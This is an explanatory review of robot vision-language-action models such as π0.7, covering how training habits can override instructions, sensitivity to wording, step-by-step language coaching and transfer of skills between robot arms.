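If every recording from one kitchen counter shows a robot putting a mug in the microwave, a model can predict the movements from the camera images alone, so using the instruction would not lower its training error. When someone later asks the robot to put the mug in the sink, it may still move toward the microwave.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, express the problem with Bayes' rule. With $o$ for the observations, $a$ for the action chunk and $\ell$ for the instruction,

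$$\pi(a \mid o, \ell) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid o)\; p(\ell \mid o, a)$$

The first factor is the habit, or what robots usually did in this scene. The second is the probability that a recording with these images and movements is labeled with this instruction. If the scene only ever came with one instruction, that probability is 1 for every recorded movement, and the text changes nothing. If the instruction never occurred in the scene, the probability is 0 for every recorded movement. The data then don't show which movement fits the instruction, and a trained network tends to follow the habit.

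Instructions can make surprisingly little difference to a robot model's success rate. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model that succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks without receiving instructions in training or testing. With instructions, the figure was 47.8%.

Fang and colleagues took three models fine-tuned on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and removed the instructions only at run time. The last column covers the part of LIBERO in which ten tasks share one scene, so the images don't show which task to do.

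| Model | Success with instructions | Success without | Without, ten tasks in one scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |

They then asked for a different but feasible task in each familiar scene. Averaged over four groups of such tasks, π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the old training task in 60.9%. When they removed the old task's object from the scene in one group of 15 tasks, π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. So the model often had the necessary skill but went for the wrong object.

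More varied data reduces the problem. On a real robot arm, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one main task per scene and tested it on four alternative tasks. Without demonstrations of the alternatives, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts. Adding one demonstration of each alternative raised this to 8, and adding two raised it to 22.

A model can also respond to the text without understanding it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests in which a robot had to choose between two objects, named either by position or by colour. GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly every time when the instruction gave the position, but only 5% of the time when it gave the colour, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The model had linked the word "red" to a downward movement, wherever the red object was.

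### Sequences of instructions in unfamiliar rooms

The broadest of Ai and colleagues' three experiments took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The rooms were messy and offered many possible tasks, so the robot couldn't easily guess what to do from the scene. The team designed 14 scenarios, each with a sequence of three to six instructions leading to a goal. The scenarios included tidying, using furniture and cleaning up spills.

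The score is the percentage of all instructions the robot followed correctly. π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6, and the paper describes its overall success rate as high.

A robot can score high on single instructions and still fail many sequences. If it follows each instruction correctly 90% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a five-step sequence without a mistake only 59% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many full sequences succeeded, how often the team repeated each scenario, or whether the robot continued after a failed step.

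### Unusual ways to name an object

Instructions given in a new room may still be familiar from training. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their data is too varied for them to easily measure how unfamiliar an instruction is. For the next experiment, they therefore wrote deliberately odd instructions and compared them with ones phrased much like those in the training data.

| Standard | Complex |
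|---|---|
| pick up the spoon | pick up the object I would use to eat soup |
| put the spoon to the left of the fork | pick up the largest bowl on the table |
| put the spoon to the right of the fork | pick up the fruit on the largest plate |

All the models succeeded on the standard instructions. π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6 on the complex ones, and subgoal images improved its results further. Since picking up a spoon takes the same movement whatever the wording, the difference probably comes mostly from how well the models understand the request.

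The images help because the world model interprets some of the request. A language model could do this with far less computing by rewriting the request as "pick up the spoon", but the paper doesn't report a comparison. Rewriting would be less useful for "the fruit on the largest plate", because identifying the fruit requires looking at the table.

### Instructions that reverse a habit

The third experiment tests dataset bias directly. In Physical Intelligence's recordings of clearing tables, robots put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a bin for dirty dishes. Ai and colleagues asked the robot to do the opposite. They also asked it to take a plate of frozen food from the microwave to the fridge, though in their recordings robots had only moved food from the fridge to the microwave.

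π0.7 significantly outperformed the earlier models on both tasks. Subgoal images were decisive only for the fridge task, where Ai and colleagues call them "critical for success". They credit the world model's training on web images. But that model also learned from the company's robot recordings, so it could have picked up the same habit and drawn the plate in the microwave. Evidently it usually didn't.

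The two tasks may differ because swapping the bins changes only where the robot drops an object, while the fridge task reverses a whole sequence. A robot holding a plate between the two appliances would normally be taking it to the microwave, and a picture of the plate on a fridge shelf clearly shows that it should go in the fridge instead.

The scoring rules affect what these results mean:

- In the bin task, the robot earns one point for each of seven dishes or utensils it puts in the trash and each of five pieces of trash it puts in the dish bin. Following the old habit scores zero. Choosing a bin at random scores 50% on average.
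- In the fridge task, it earns one point each for opening the microwave, closing it, taking out the plate, opening the fridge, putting the plate inside and closing the fridge. A robot that opens and closes both doors without touching the plate scores 67%.

The bin task is therefore the clearer test of whether a robot follows text instructions. For the fridge task, the share of attempts that ended with the plate in the fridge would be more informative than the average score.

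Guidance might be an easier way to overcome a habit than pictures. Fang and colleagues compared the movements a model predicts with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference, much as π0.7 does with its quality labels. In the test on a real arm with one demonstration of each alternative task, this raised successes from 8 to 20 out of 40. Ai and colleagues note that π0.7 can use guidance for any part of the prompt, but they applied it only to the metadata.

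Guidance might not work as well for π0.7's text. Fang and colleagues got their real-arm result by training a second model that never received instructions. When they instead fine-tuned a single model with the text randomly removed, the usual way to prepare a model for guidance, success on one group of simulated tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7% because the model had learned to act without using the text. π0.7's training also includes some prompts with missing text, though often with subgoal images in its place.

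### Limits of the comparison

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 only with their company's earlier models, on the company's own robots and on tasks it chose. The results show progress over those models, but not whether π0.7 follows instructions better than models from other developers.

This choice of comparison makes sense for the reversed tasks. A model from another company might never have learned to put dishes in the dish bin, so the reversed instruction wouldn't conflict with its training. The other two experiments don't have this problem and could have included outside models, at least after some training on the company's robots.

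The experiments also don't show what made π0.7 better, because the team did not repeat them with versions that were each trained without one of its new ingredients. The only comparison of this kind is π0.7 with and without generated subgoal images.

### How much a single word can matter

None of the three experiments tests whether π0.7 responds the same way when someone rewords a request. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) studied this in simulation with two predecessors of π0.7, a version of π0 fine-tuned on Bridge (a set of tabletop recordings) and the version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO. They ran each phrase 72 times on π0 and 50 times on π0.5, and found some very large differences between phrases.

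| Model | Instruction | Success | Changed instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | switch on the stove | 100% | switch on the hot plate | 2% |
| π0.5 | fire up the stove | 100% | turn on the stove | 6% |
| π0 | purple eggplant goes on the sponge | 69% | the same without "purple" | 8% |

These are extreme cases that the researchers searched for, but the effects are far too large to be chance. Even changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success rate by 44 percentage points. This version of π0 had already trained on rephrased instructions, the standard remedy for sensitivity to wording.

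Ordinary users would run into the problem too. Watts and Cui asked people to describe 12 tasks in their own words and received 37 responses from people aged 11 to 85. π0 succeeded 23.0% of the time with their wording and 36.1% with the benchmark's standard wording.

Sensitivity to wording can also make a model look worse at new tasks than it is. With standard wording, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks whose object names were missing from its fine-tuning data. When Watts and Cui searched for the best wording of each task, the gap shrank to 3 points.

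π0.5 copes with many ordinary changes. On tasks from its fine-tuning data, it succeeded 93.6% of the time with natural rephrasings. Deliberately convoluted wording cut its success from 97% to 47%. On tasks outside that data, convoluted wording made no measurable difference, with success at 52% before and 48% after. Watts and Cui suggest that the model pays attention to language only where its training taught it to.

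This helps explain why other studies of π0.5 disagree. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), π0.5's success rate stayed within 5 points of the original when the researchers reworded object names. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrased instructions cut its success on two-armed tasks by 63.6% relative to the original, and random words cut it by 91.2%. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) warns that any single figure for robustness to language depends heavily on how the testers change the wording.

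A model that behaves the same when an instruction is reworded may simply be ignoring the instruction. *Colosseum V2* also tested ACT, a simpler model, whose success fell by less than 1% with paraphrases and hardly changed with random words. A useful test therefore needs both rewordings, which shouldn't change the model's behaviour, and different instructions, which should. Ai and colleagues' reversed tasks provide the different instructions for π0.7.

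The errors may come from the part of the network that produces movements. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a robot a paraphrased instruction but, just before the model's final stage, replaced one internal signal with the signal from the original instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%. The language part had evidently kept the correct task, and the error arose in the later stages.

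### Finding words that work

Watts and Cui tried to improve the wording of instructions without changing the robot model. They gave a language model thousands of phrases with their scores and had it write 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Another model then rewrote each new instruction once, before the robot moved. On the 12 held-out tasks, this raised π0's success rate by a relative 16 to 27%, or roughly 4 to 6 percentage points. For π0.5, it raised the success rate with natural rephrasings from 93.6% to 97.8% on familiar tasks but didn't help on unfamiliar ones.

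Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, went further and changed the instruction while the robot worked. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to take in camera images and issue a new instruction each time the robot model computed an action chunk. They generated 16 variants of each instruction sequence, ran them on the robot model and trained on the most successful. The vision-language model does a similar job to π0.7's high-level policy, but it learns its wording by trial and error.

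In one demonstration with a real arm, a person took a green cube out of the blue basket after the robot had placed it there. With the original instruction, π0.5 then put the cube in the orange basket. When it instead received the live instruction "Put the green block in the blue bin", it recovered.

A new instruction can also make the robot less likely to succeed, so Jeong and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether it would help. If the network predicted that it wouldn't, the robot kept the original wording. Over 10,000 simulated attempts with π0.5, the success rate was 70.9% when the system always changed the instruction and 76.0% when it could keep the original. The method also raised the success rate of MolmoAct2, a model from another group, from 40.0% to 76.7% over 30 trials of sorting cubes with a real arm.

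### Does this research apply to π0.7?

None of these studies tested π0.7. Jeong and colleagues cite it, but their experiments use π0.5 and MolmoAct2.

There are reasons to expect π0.7 to be less sensitive to wording. Most of the tested models had been fine-tuned on small datasets with a few fixed phrases, and Watts and Cui found that single-word changes mattered far more on tasks from those datasets. For π0.5, 44% of the phrase pairs they tried showed a significant difference on such tasks, compared with 5% on other tasks. π0.7 was trained on much more varied text, and Ai and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning.

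π0.7 is probably at least somewhat sensitive to how instructions are worded, and its air fryer trial involved half an hour of rewording. Subgoal images may not solve this problem, because the world model generates them from the same text and could draw the wrong scene. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* found that a model that used video prediction to choose its actions was still sensitive to wording.

Fine-tuning could also bring back the old weaknesses. A company that trains π0.7 on one task at one workstation would recreate the conditions in which π0.5 ignored instructions. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that recording at least a few demonstrations of other tasks in the same scene would help.

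## How does language coaching take the robot through an unfamiliar task?

In language coaching, a person watches the robot and tells it the next step whenever it is ready. These instructions fill the subtask field of the prompt, which the high-level policy otherwise provides. With coaching, π0.7 could do long kitchen tasks that it couldn't finish from a single instruction. The team then used the recorded instructions to train a high-level policy that replaces the coach.

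### Short tasks and long tasks

π0.7 didn't need a coach for short tasks. Ai and colleagues had it press down the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a rice cooker, spin a desk fan and a set of gears, and wipe a ruler and a pair of headphones with a cloth. They had collected no robot data specifically for these tasks. They report strong performance from a plain instruction, though again without printed percentages.

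These tasks are new mostly because of the object involved. A robot that has pushed many things down has most of what it needs to press a plunger. The French press test has only one scoring point, for pushing the plunger through the coffee to the bottom. The rice-scooping test has three, for picking up the scoop, filling it and pouring the rice into the cooker.

Long tasks have several stages and can take up to five minutes. According to Ai and colleagues, simply asking the robot to do one would not work. Their announcement describes an attempt in which they told the robot only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. They call the attempt reasonable. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the job but didn't finish.

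A coach can limit how errors add up over a long task. If each of five steps works 80% of the time, having the robot retry each failed step once raises its chance of completing all five from 33% to 82%, if the first failure hasn't ruined anything. The paper doesn't say how often a coach could repeat or change an instruction, so the results describe what the robot and an attentive person achieved together.

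Choosing the steps of an unfamiliar task is probably harder for the model than carrying them out. For a familiar task, the training data shows which step comes next and how to do it. Nobody had recorded the air fryer task, so the data didn't show which steps it needs or in what order. But the data did contain many examples of opening things, picking up food and putting objects into containers. A coach therefore gives the model the steps in order, and the model carries them out.

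### Loading the air fryer

Ai and colleagues give "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato" as examples of a coach's instructions. The table shows how the work is divided in a five-step session.

| Step | What the person decides | What π0.7 has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the handle | The basket has to come out before anything can go in | Which part is the handle, which arm to use and how to grip it |
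| Open the air fryer | The grip is firm enough to pull | The direction to pull and how far |
| Pick up the sweet potato | The basket is open wide enough | Where to hold an uneven object so that it will fit |
| Put it in the basket | The robot has the potato securely | A path over the rim and the moment to let go |
| Close the basket | The potato is inside and nothing sticks out | Where to push and when the basket is fully in |

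The person never supplies a joint angle or moves the arm, so everything in the last column has to come from the model's training, with help from generated subgoal images if the team uses them. According to the announcement, this is harder than it seems because the robot has to understand fine-grained instructions and connect them to the right objects.

The coach's timing matters too. If the coach says "pick up the sweet potato" while the basket is only half open, the robot may turn away from the air fryer and later find no room for the potato. If the coach waits too long, the robot still has the instruction to open the basket and may start pulling on it when it is already open. Recordings of good coaching therefore show both which step comes next and what the scene looks like when the previous step is done.

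### The coached trials

The team tested coaching on three kitchen tasks, each with its own scoring rules.

| Task | Points | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Loading an air fryer | 4 | Opening it, picking up the sweet potato, placing it inside, closing the air fryer |
| Unloading an air fryer | 2 | Getting all eight fake fries out of the basket, getting all of them onto the plate |
| Toasting a bagel | 7 | Opening the toaster oven, inserting half a bagel, closing the oven, turning the knob, fetching a plate from an overhead cabinet, taking out the bagel, putting it on the plate |

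π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, which performed very poorly even with coaching. Generated subgoal images improved its results further. According to Ai and colleagues, none of the models had training data with robot actions for these particular tasks, although similar appliances appeared elsewhere in the data.

The scores are hard to compare between tasks. On the loading task, a robot that opens and closes the air fryer without touching the potato gets 50%. On the unloading task, a robot that leaves one fry in the basket gets 0% if the scoring rules are read strictly.

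The earlier models' failure is weak evidence of whether they knew what an air fryer was. Coaching can't help a model that doesn't follow individual instructions, and Ai and colleagues attribute the poor results to that. But it isn't clear whether the coaches looked for the best wording for each model. If they chose phrases that suited π0.7 and reused them for π0.5, the wording could account for some of the difference.

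A more important gap for judging coaching is that the reported comparisons are between coached models, so they don't show how many points π0.7 would have earned on each task from a single instruction. The team says a single instruction wouldn't work, and the video shows the unfinished attempt. This evidence is believable, but it doesn't show how much coaching helps.

### The rise from 5% to 95%

Lucy Xiaoyang Shi, one of the π0.7 researchers, told TechCrunch that success in an early air fryer trial rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour of rewording the instructions. Many reports cite this figure, and some present it as a comparison between the robot with and without coaching.

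The change in Shi's account was in the wording, so it illustrates how to explain a task to the model. It doesn't show what step-by-step coaching adds to a well-worded single instruction. A coach also has to find words that work, but a team could improve its wording or its coaching without improving the other.

A jump from 5% to 95% is plausible, given how strongly single words affected π0.5 in Watts and Cui's simulations, but 95% may not be typical of π0.7. Ai and colleagues report 60 to 80% for unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, compared with more than 90% for many familiar tasks. Neither the paper nor the company's announcement includes the 5% or 95% figures. They are best read as an anecdote about one task, and as a warning that a low score on a new task may come from the instruction.

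They also make it less clear that anyone can teach the robot by talking to it, because the person who did the rewording presumably knew the model well. Ai and colleagues report no trial in which people from outside the company coached π0.7.

### From coaching to autonomy

A coached robot still needs a person for every attempt. To remove the person, the team fine-tuned π0.7 itself as a high-level policy, which produces text where the original produces movements. In symbols, it learns

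$$p_\phi(\hat{\ell}_t \mid o_t, \ell, \hat{\ell}_{<t})$$

which is the probability of each possible next instruction $\hat{\ell}_t$, given the robot's observations $o_t$, the overall task $\ell$ and the earlier instructions $\hat{\ell}_{<t}$. The symbol $\phi$ stands for this policy's parameters, which are separate from those of the model that moves the arms.

Each coaching session supplies training examples that pair the camera images, the task and the instructions so far with what the coach said next. The policy learns to produce the coach's words, much as the action expert learns to produce a teleoperator's movements.

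The policy receives the earlier instructions because images can be ambiguous. Once the bagel is in the toaster oven and the door is closed, the scene may look nearly the same before and after the robot turns the knob. A policy that received only the current images might give the instruction to turn the knob twice or not at all. The list of past instructions lets it distinguish the two situations.

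In the announcement, Ai and colleagues show the robot loading the air fryer under such a policy, with subgoal images generated from each new instruction. They write that the trained high-level policy significantly improved fully autonomous execution without additional teleoperation.

The team tested the method on five unfamiliar tasks. On each, they compared live coaching with a high-level policy trained on the coaching sessions. The robot did about as well running autonomously with this policy as it did with a live coach. This is encouraging because a policy that imitates a coach would normally do somewhat worse than the coach.

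Coaching teaches the robot the order of the steps, when to move from one to the next, and how to word them for π0.7, but it doesn't teach new movements. π0.7, the model that controls the arms, needs no change, and the paper describes none. If π0.7 can't turn a stiff knob when instructed by a person, it can't do so when instructed by the high-level policy either. A task that needs an unfamiliar movement would still require demonstrations or practice on the robot. Ai and colleagues suggest more detailed coaching and reinforcement learning as future ways to learn from such a task.

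Ai and colleagues leave out details that would help show how much the high-level policy understands. They say they coached the robot "multiple times", but they don't give the number of sessions per task or say whether they tested the autonomous version in the kitchen where the coaching took place. With the same appliance on the same counter, a fixed list of five instructions might do almost as well. Comparing the policy with such a list would show whether the policy reacts to what the robot has done, for example by repeating "pick up the sweet potato" after the robot has dropped it.

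Coaching also takes time, because a coach has to watch the whole attempt, just as a teleoperator has to control the robot throughout. But a coach doesn't need a control rig or practice operating the robot's arms.

### Instructions that describe and instructions that work

A company could also train a high-level policy without coaching, by having people or a model describe existing recordings. Jeong and colleagues tested a version of this idea with π0.5. They recorded 50 videos per task of π0.5 controlling a robot, had a vision-language model describe what the robot was doing in each frame, and trained their instruction-giving model on these descriptions.

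The described videos helped in the environments used for training, but in other environments this version did worse than π0.5 with the original instruction. An accurate description of a movement doesn't always make the robot perform it when given as an instruction. This version outperformed the original in both kinds of environment only after the researchers added their search for wording that worked.

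Coaching data should have some of this advantage from the start. The coach sees how the robot responds and can drop phrases that fail, so the successful part of a session contains wording that has worked at least once. The π0.7 team does not say whether it removed the failed phrases before training. If those phrases stayed in the data, the high-level policy would have learned to repeat them.

### Hi Robot

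Using language to choose a robot's steps predates this kind of model. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) recounts how Google's SayCan system had a language model break down tasks in April 2022. To clean a spill, it could list steps such as finding a rag and going to the spill. Other software then had to turn each step into movements, which turned out to be the harder part of many tasks.

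*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes Physical Intelligence's own two-model system, built on π0. A high-level model reads a request and the camera images and issues short commands, and a low-level model carries them out. The high-level model chooses a new command every second, or immediately when the user says something. It can also answer the user aloud.

Hi Robot trained its high-level model on invented user requests and labelled skills, not on live coaching. It divided teleoperated demonstrations into skills of one to three seconds, such as picking up a piece of lettuce. A large vision-language model then received the images and the skill label and invented something a user might have said just before. For a segment in which the robot picks up a KitKat, it might invent "Can you get me something sweet?"

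The tests covered clearing a table, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. The evaluator didn't know which method was running. One measure was the share of commands that fitted both the request and the scene. Hi Robot averaged more than 40% higher on this measure than GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that chose from a list of the low-level model's most common skills. GPT-4o often lost track of the situation after the robot started moving. It told the robot to pick up something new while the gripper was still full, and once to "pick up bermuda triangle".

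The invented requests helped a great deal. A version trained without them chose commands that matched the images but ignored what the user had asked for, and it put pickles in a sandwich for someone who had ruled them out. The separate high-level step also helped. A single model trained on the same data often went back to clearing everything from the table when asked to remove only the yellowish things.

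In one Hi Robot condition, an expert typed the commands in place of the high-level model. The low-level model then worked almost flawlessly, and Shi and colleagues conclude that most failures came from choosing the wrong step. Coaching π0.7 through the air fryer task gave a similar result, but that job was new to the model. Hi Robot's low-level model had already trained on demonstrations of the same general jobs, and only the request was new.

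The person's role also changed. In Hi Robot, the expert showed how well the system could do with ideal commands, and Shi and colleagues note that relying on people this way doesn't scale. For π0.7, the person's commands became training data. Shi and colleagues also describe a limitation of Hi Robot, that its two models learn about each other's abilities only through the training examples. Coaching could ease this limitation, because the person finds out which commands the robot can carry out and the recordings preserve that knowledge.

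### CoachSI

By late 2026, researchers had replaced the human coach with a general vision-language model and used the results to change the robot model itself. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*, worked with simulated kitchens and a world action model called OpenWAM. Their method has four steps:

1. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, watches the robot and picks the next step from a prepared list. It makes a new choice before every action chunk.
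2. The researchers keep only the attempts in which the robot completes the whole task.
3. They replace the coach's instructions in these recordings with the overall task, such as warming a croissant in a pan.
4. They fine-tune the robot model on the relabelled recordings and then run it without the coach.

The third step removes the need for the coach. The recordings now show the robot completing the task in response to the task instruction alone, so the robot model learns to choose the steps of the task by itself.

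The researchers compared this with other sources of practice data on 18 long tasks. Each fine-tuned model used the same amount of data, 80% of which was shared across models. They tested every model in 20 kitchens it hadn't practised in, three times per task and kitchen, for 1,080 attempts.

| Robot model | Coach present in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 47.4% |
| Original | Yes | 41.9% |
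| Fine-tuned on more human demonstrations | No | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned on its own successes | No | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuned on coached successes, coach used camera images | No | 56.8% |
| Fine-tuned on coached successes, coach read the simulator's data | No | 59.3% |
| The same, but with the coach's instructions left in the recordings | No | 51.7% |

The best-performing coach received a text description of every object's location, which is available in simulation but not in a real kitchen. The 56.8% result is a better guide to what a real robot might gain, and it is still 7.3 points above the result of the model fine-tuned on human demonstrations (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 13.9).

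Coached practice worked better because it included successes the robot couldn't achieve alone. A third of the 694 coached successes started from positions where the uncoached robot failed. The success rate rose from 18.3% to 70.0% for filling a kettle and from 41.7% to 86.7% for heating a mug, but four of the 18 tasks didn't improve.

### Does a stuck robot only need the next step?

Tao and colleagues argue that long tasks fail because the robot cannot identify the next step, although it already has the skill to perform it. To test this, they collected 500 moments at which a robot had made no progress for 320 time steps. They used two robot models, OpenWAM and Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and continued from each moment with different instructions.

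When the task instruction was left unchanged, the robot stayed stuck in 97% of the continuations. Naming the correct next step made it 4.6 times as likely to complete that step. Rephrasing the task instruction made no clear difference, with a gain of 1.3 points and a confidence interval that includes zero. Naming a wrong step was worse than changing nothing, so the improvement came from the content of the instruction rather than from new wording.

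The factor of 4.6 makes the effect sound larger than it is. Combined with the gain of 10.5 percentage points, it implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%. Even with the correct instruction, the robot failed to complete the next step within 320 time steps in nearly nine out of ten cases. In some cases it may have needed more time, since the gap was still growing at 640 steps. But in many it was probably stuck for another reason, such as an awkward arm position or an object out of reach.

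This finding differs from Shi's account of the air fryer, in which rewording alone made an enormous difference. Both can be right, because rewording helps when a model fails from the start by misinterpreting a phrase. A model that interprets the task correctly but stops halfway needs different information. Coaching can help with both problems.

CoachSI also tests an easier situation than π0.7's. OpenWAM had already trained on demonstrations of long kitchen tasks, and only the kitchens were new. Its coach only had to identify the first unfinished step on a prepared list, while the person coaching π0.7 had to come up with the steps. The listed steps were also written in the same style as the instructions in OpenWAM's training data.

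On that narrower job, the vision-language model achieved 91% of the gain from a coach that always gave the right step, using only camera images. GPT-4o did poorly in the Hi Robot tests in early 2025, but general models have improved considerably since then. Williams reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify gripper positions directly, although it has to pause for seconds at a time to reason. These pauses are too long for controlling an arm but would matter less for a coach. If toasting a bagel takes five minutes and seven steps, the coach has an average of 43 seconds per step.

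Tao and colleagues fine-tuned only the part of OpenWAM that predicts video, not the part that produces movements. They take this as evidence that the robot already had the skills. The movement part received no training on new actions, though its output can still change because it uses the video part's internal activations. π0.7 has a similar division between backbone and action expert. Its coached episodes could be relabelled in the same way and used to fine-tune the backbone, which might make the high-level policy unnecessary for those tasks. Ai and colleagues don't report trying this.

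### When a coach does harm

In the CoachSI tests, the original model's success rate was 5.5 points lower with the coach than without it. With the coach, the robot succeeded in 28.7% of the attempts it had failed alone, or about 15% of all attempts. About 21% of all attempts must therefore have gone from success to failure. Some results would change in any repeated test, because the robot doesn't move the same way twice. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and the losses were clearly larger.

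Tao and colleagues explain that the coach redirected robots that would have finished on their own. The coach made an average of 43 choices per attempt, so it had many opportunities to interrupt. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the researchers discard the failed attempts.

Jeong and colleagues keep the coach but let it speak only if their prediction network, $\psi$, predicts a large enough gain for the scene and task. To set the threshold, they collect test cases in which the new instructions did harm, and use

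$$\hat{q}_\alpha = \mathrm{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\{\psi(x_i) : \text{the new instructions lowered success in case } i\}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, 90% of the harmful cases have predictions below the threshold, so the system allows coaching at most about 10% of the time in new situations where it would do harm. This guarantee holds only if the new situations resemble the test cases. In familiar environments, the complete system improved π0.5's performance by 24.7% in simulation and by 65.0% on a real arm.

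π0.7's high-level policy has no such check in the published procedure. In the five-task comparison, that probably made little difference, because π0.7 was unlikely to finish those tasks alone and a coach had few successes to spoil. The risk is greater on jobs such as replacing a trash bag, which π0.7 can do from one general instruction.

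## Can skills recorded on one robot be used by another?

π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial UR5e arms in 80% of attempts, although the company had never recorded anyone folding laundry with those arms. Researchers call this cross-embodiment transfer, an embodiment being a particular robot body with its arms, grippers and cameras. If it works reliably, a company could record a skill on cheap, light arms and then use it on heavy ones, where demonstrations cost much more.

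### Why copied movements fail

The simplest way to transfer a skill would be to replay the recorded joint angles on the new robot. This fails as soon as the arms differ in length. For an arm with two segments of lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$ that moves in a vertical plane, the gripper's horizontal distance $x$ and height $y$ from the shoulder are

$$x = l_1\cos q_1 + l_2\cos(q_1+q_2), \qquad y = l_1\sin q_1 + l_2\sin(q_1+q_2)$$

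where $q_1$ is the shoulder angle and $q_2$ the elbow angle. With the shoulder at 60° and the elbow at −60°, two 30-centimetre segments put the gripper 45 centimetres out and 26 centimetres up. Two 45-centimetre segments at the same angles put it 67.5 centimetres out and 39 centimetres up, so a gripper that should be closing on a sleeve closes on air.

Replaying gripper positions instead of joint angles fixes that error but leaves others:

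- **Placement.** An arm mounted at the side of a table may be unable to reach a point that is easy to reach from the front edge, or may have to approach it from another direction.
- **Weight.** A heavy arm is slow to start and stop. If it tries to follow a light arm's quick movement, it lags behind and may overshoot.
- **Gripper shape.** Thin fingers can slide under a hem where thick ones push the cloth away.

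A model that transfers a skill therefore has to keep the purpose of a movement and change the movement itself.

### The small robot and the UR5e

Most of the folding data came from the company's static robot, which has two lightweight arms with six joints each, placed at one edge of the table. The UR5e arms are much longer and heavier, stand at the sides of the table, and have differently shaped grippers and fingers. In their announcement, Ai and colleagues say the UR5e is hard to teleoperate because its arms have a lot of inertia and its grippers are relatively imprecise.

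The team had recorded other tasks on the UR5e, including two of the tasks in the next table, so π0.7 had already learned how these arms respond to commands. To fold a shirt with them, it had to combine this with what it had learned about folding shirts elsewhere.

### From setting a table to folding a shirt

Ai and colleagues tested six tasks, each on a robot that had not supplied the data for that task. The table lists them roughly in order of difficulty.

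| Task | Source of the recordings | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types of robot | Small two-armed robot | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack | Two-armed UR5e | Small two-armed robot | π0.6 and π0.7 did well, π0.5 very poorly |
| Nesting plastic containers and stacking their lids | Two-armed UR5e | Small two-armed robot | π0.6 and π0.7 did well, π0.5 very poorly |
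| Putting two shirts in a grocery bag | Small two-armed robot | One-armed UR5e | π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6 |
| Folding a towel | Small two-armed robot | Two-armed UR5e | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |
| Folding a T-shirt | Small two-armed robot | Two-armed UR5e | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

Setting a table is the easiest case because the model had examples from several robots and could learn what they had in common. For the backpack and the containers, the examples came from only one robot, which was much larger than the one in the test. π0.6 handled the switch to a smaller robot without subgoal images, so a model doesn't need them for moderate transfer, and whatever improved between π0.5 and π0.6 was enough.

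On the last three tasks, the target robot is larger than the source, but the difference in training data may matter as much as the difference in size. The backpack and container tests used the small robot, whose type of arm was the most common in π0.7's training data. The folding tests used the UR5e, which supplied far less of that data. The harder tests therefore combine an unfamiliar pairing with a less familiar robot, and the results don't show which of these caused π0.5 and π0.6 to fall behind.

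The scoring for the grocery bag is also generous. The robot earns one point for picking up each shirt and another for getting it fully into the bag, so it can score 50% without bagging anything. The rules allowed language commands during the attempt, and their timing mattered, but Ai and colleagues don't say whether the team used them. If the team did, π0.7's lead could come partly from following instructions better, as it did in the coached kitchen tasks.

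### Changes of strategy

Operators of the small robot use both of its arms to bag a shirt. One arm holds the bag open while the other puts the shirt in, because the robot is too short to do it any other way. On the taller UR5e, π0.7 picked up the shirt and placed it in the bag with a single arm. Ai and colleagues say that the model "discovers" this strategy. However, the robot in this test had only one arm, so it could not have held the bag open with another. π0.7 dropped half of the recorded behaviour and finished the job with the rest, which a program that replays movements could not do.

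Both robots in the folding test have two arms, but the grasp still changed. Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically, which suits arms mounted at the sides of the table.

Ai and colleagues compare this grasp only with the folding recordings from the small robot. If operators also grasped things vertically when they recorded other tasks on the UR5e, π0.7 could have combined a grasp learned from the UR5e with a folding sequence learned from the small robot. That would still be useful and would fit the company's description of compositional generalization, but it is a smaller step than producing a new grasp. The team could check by measuring the gripper's angle in the UR5e recordings of other tasks.

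### The comparison with human operators

To judge how good the folding was, the team had people fold shirts by remote control with the same UR5e arms. It chose ten teleoperators from the top 2% of its staff by experience, with an average of about 375 hours across all robots. According to the announcement, they had collected the folding data on the small robot. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e, although the paper charts their earlier hours on that robot. Much like the model, they had experience of folding but not of folding with these arms.

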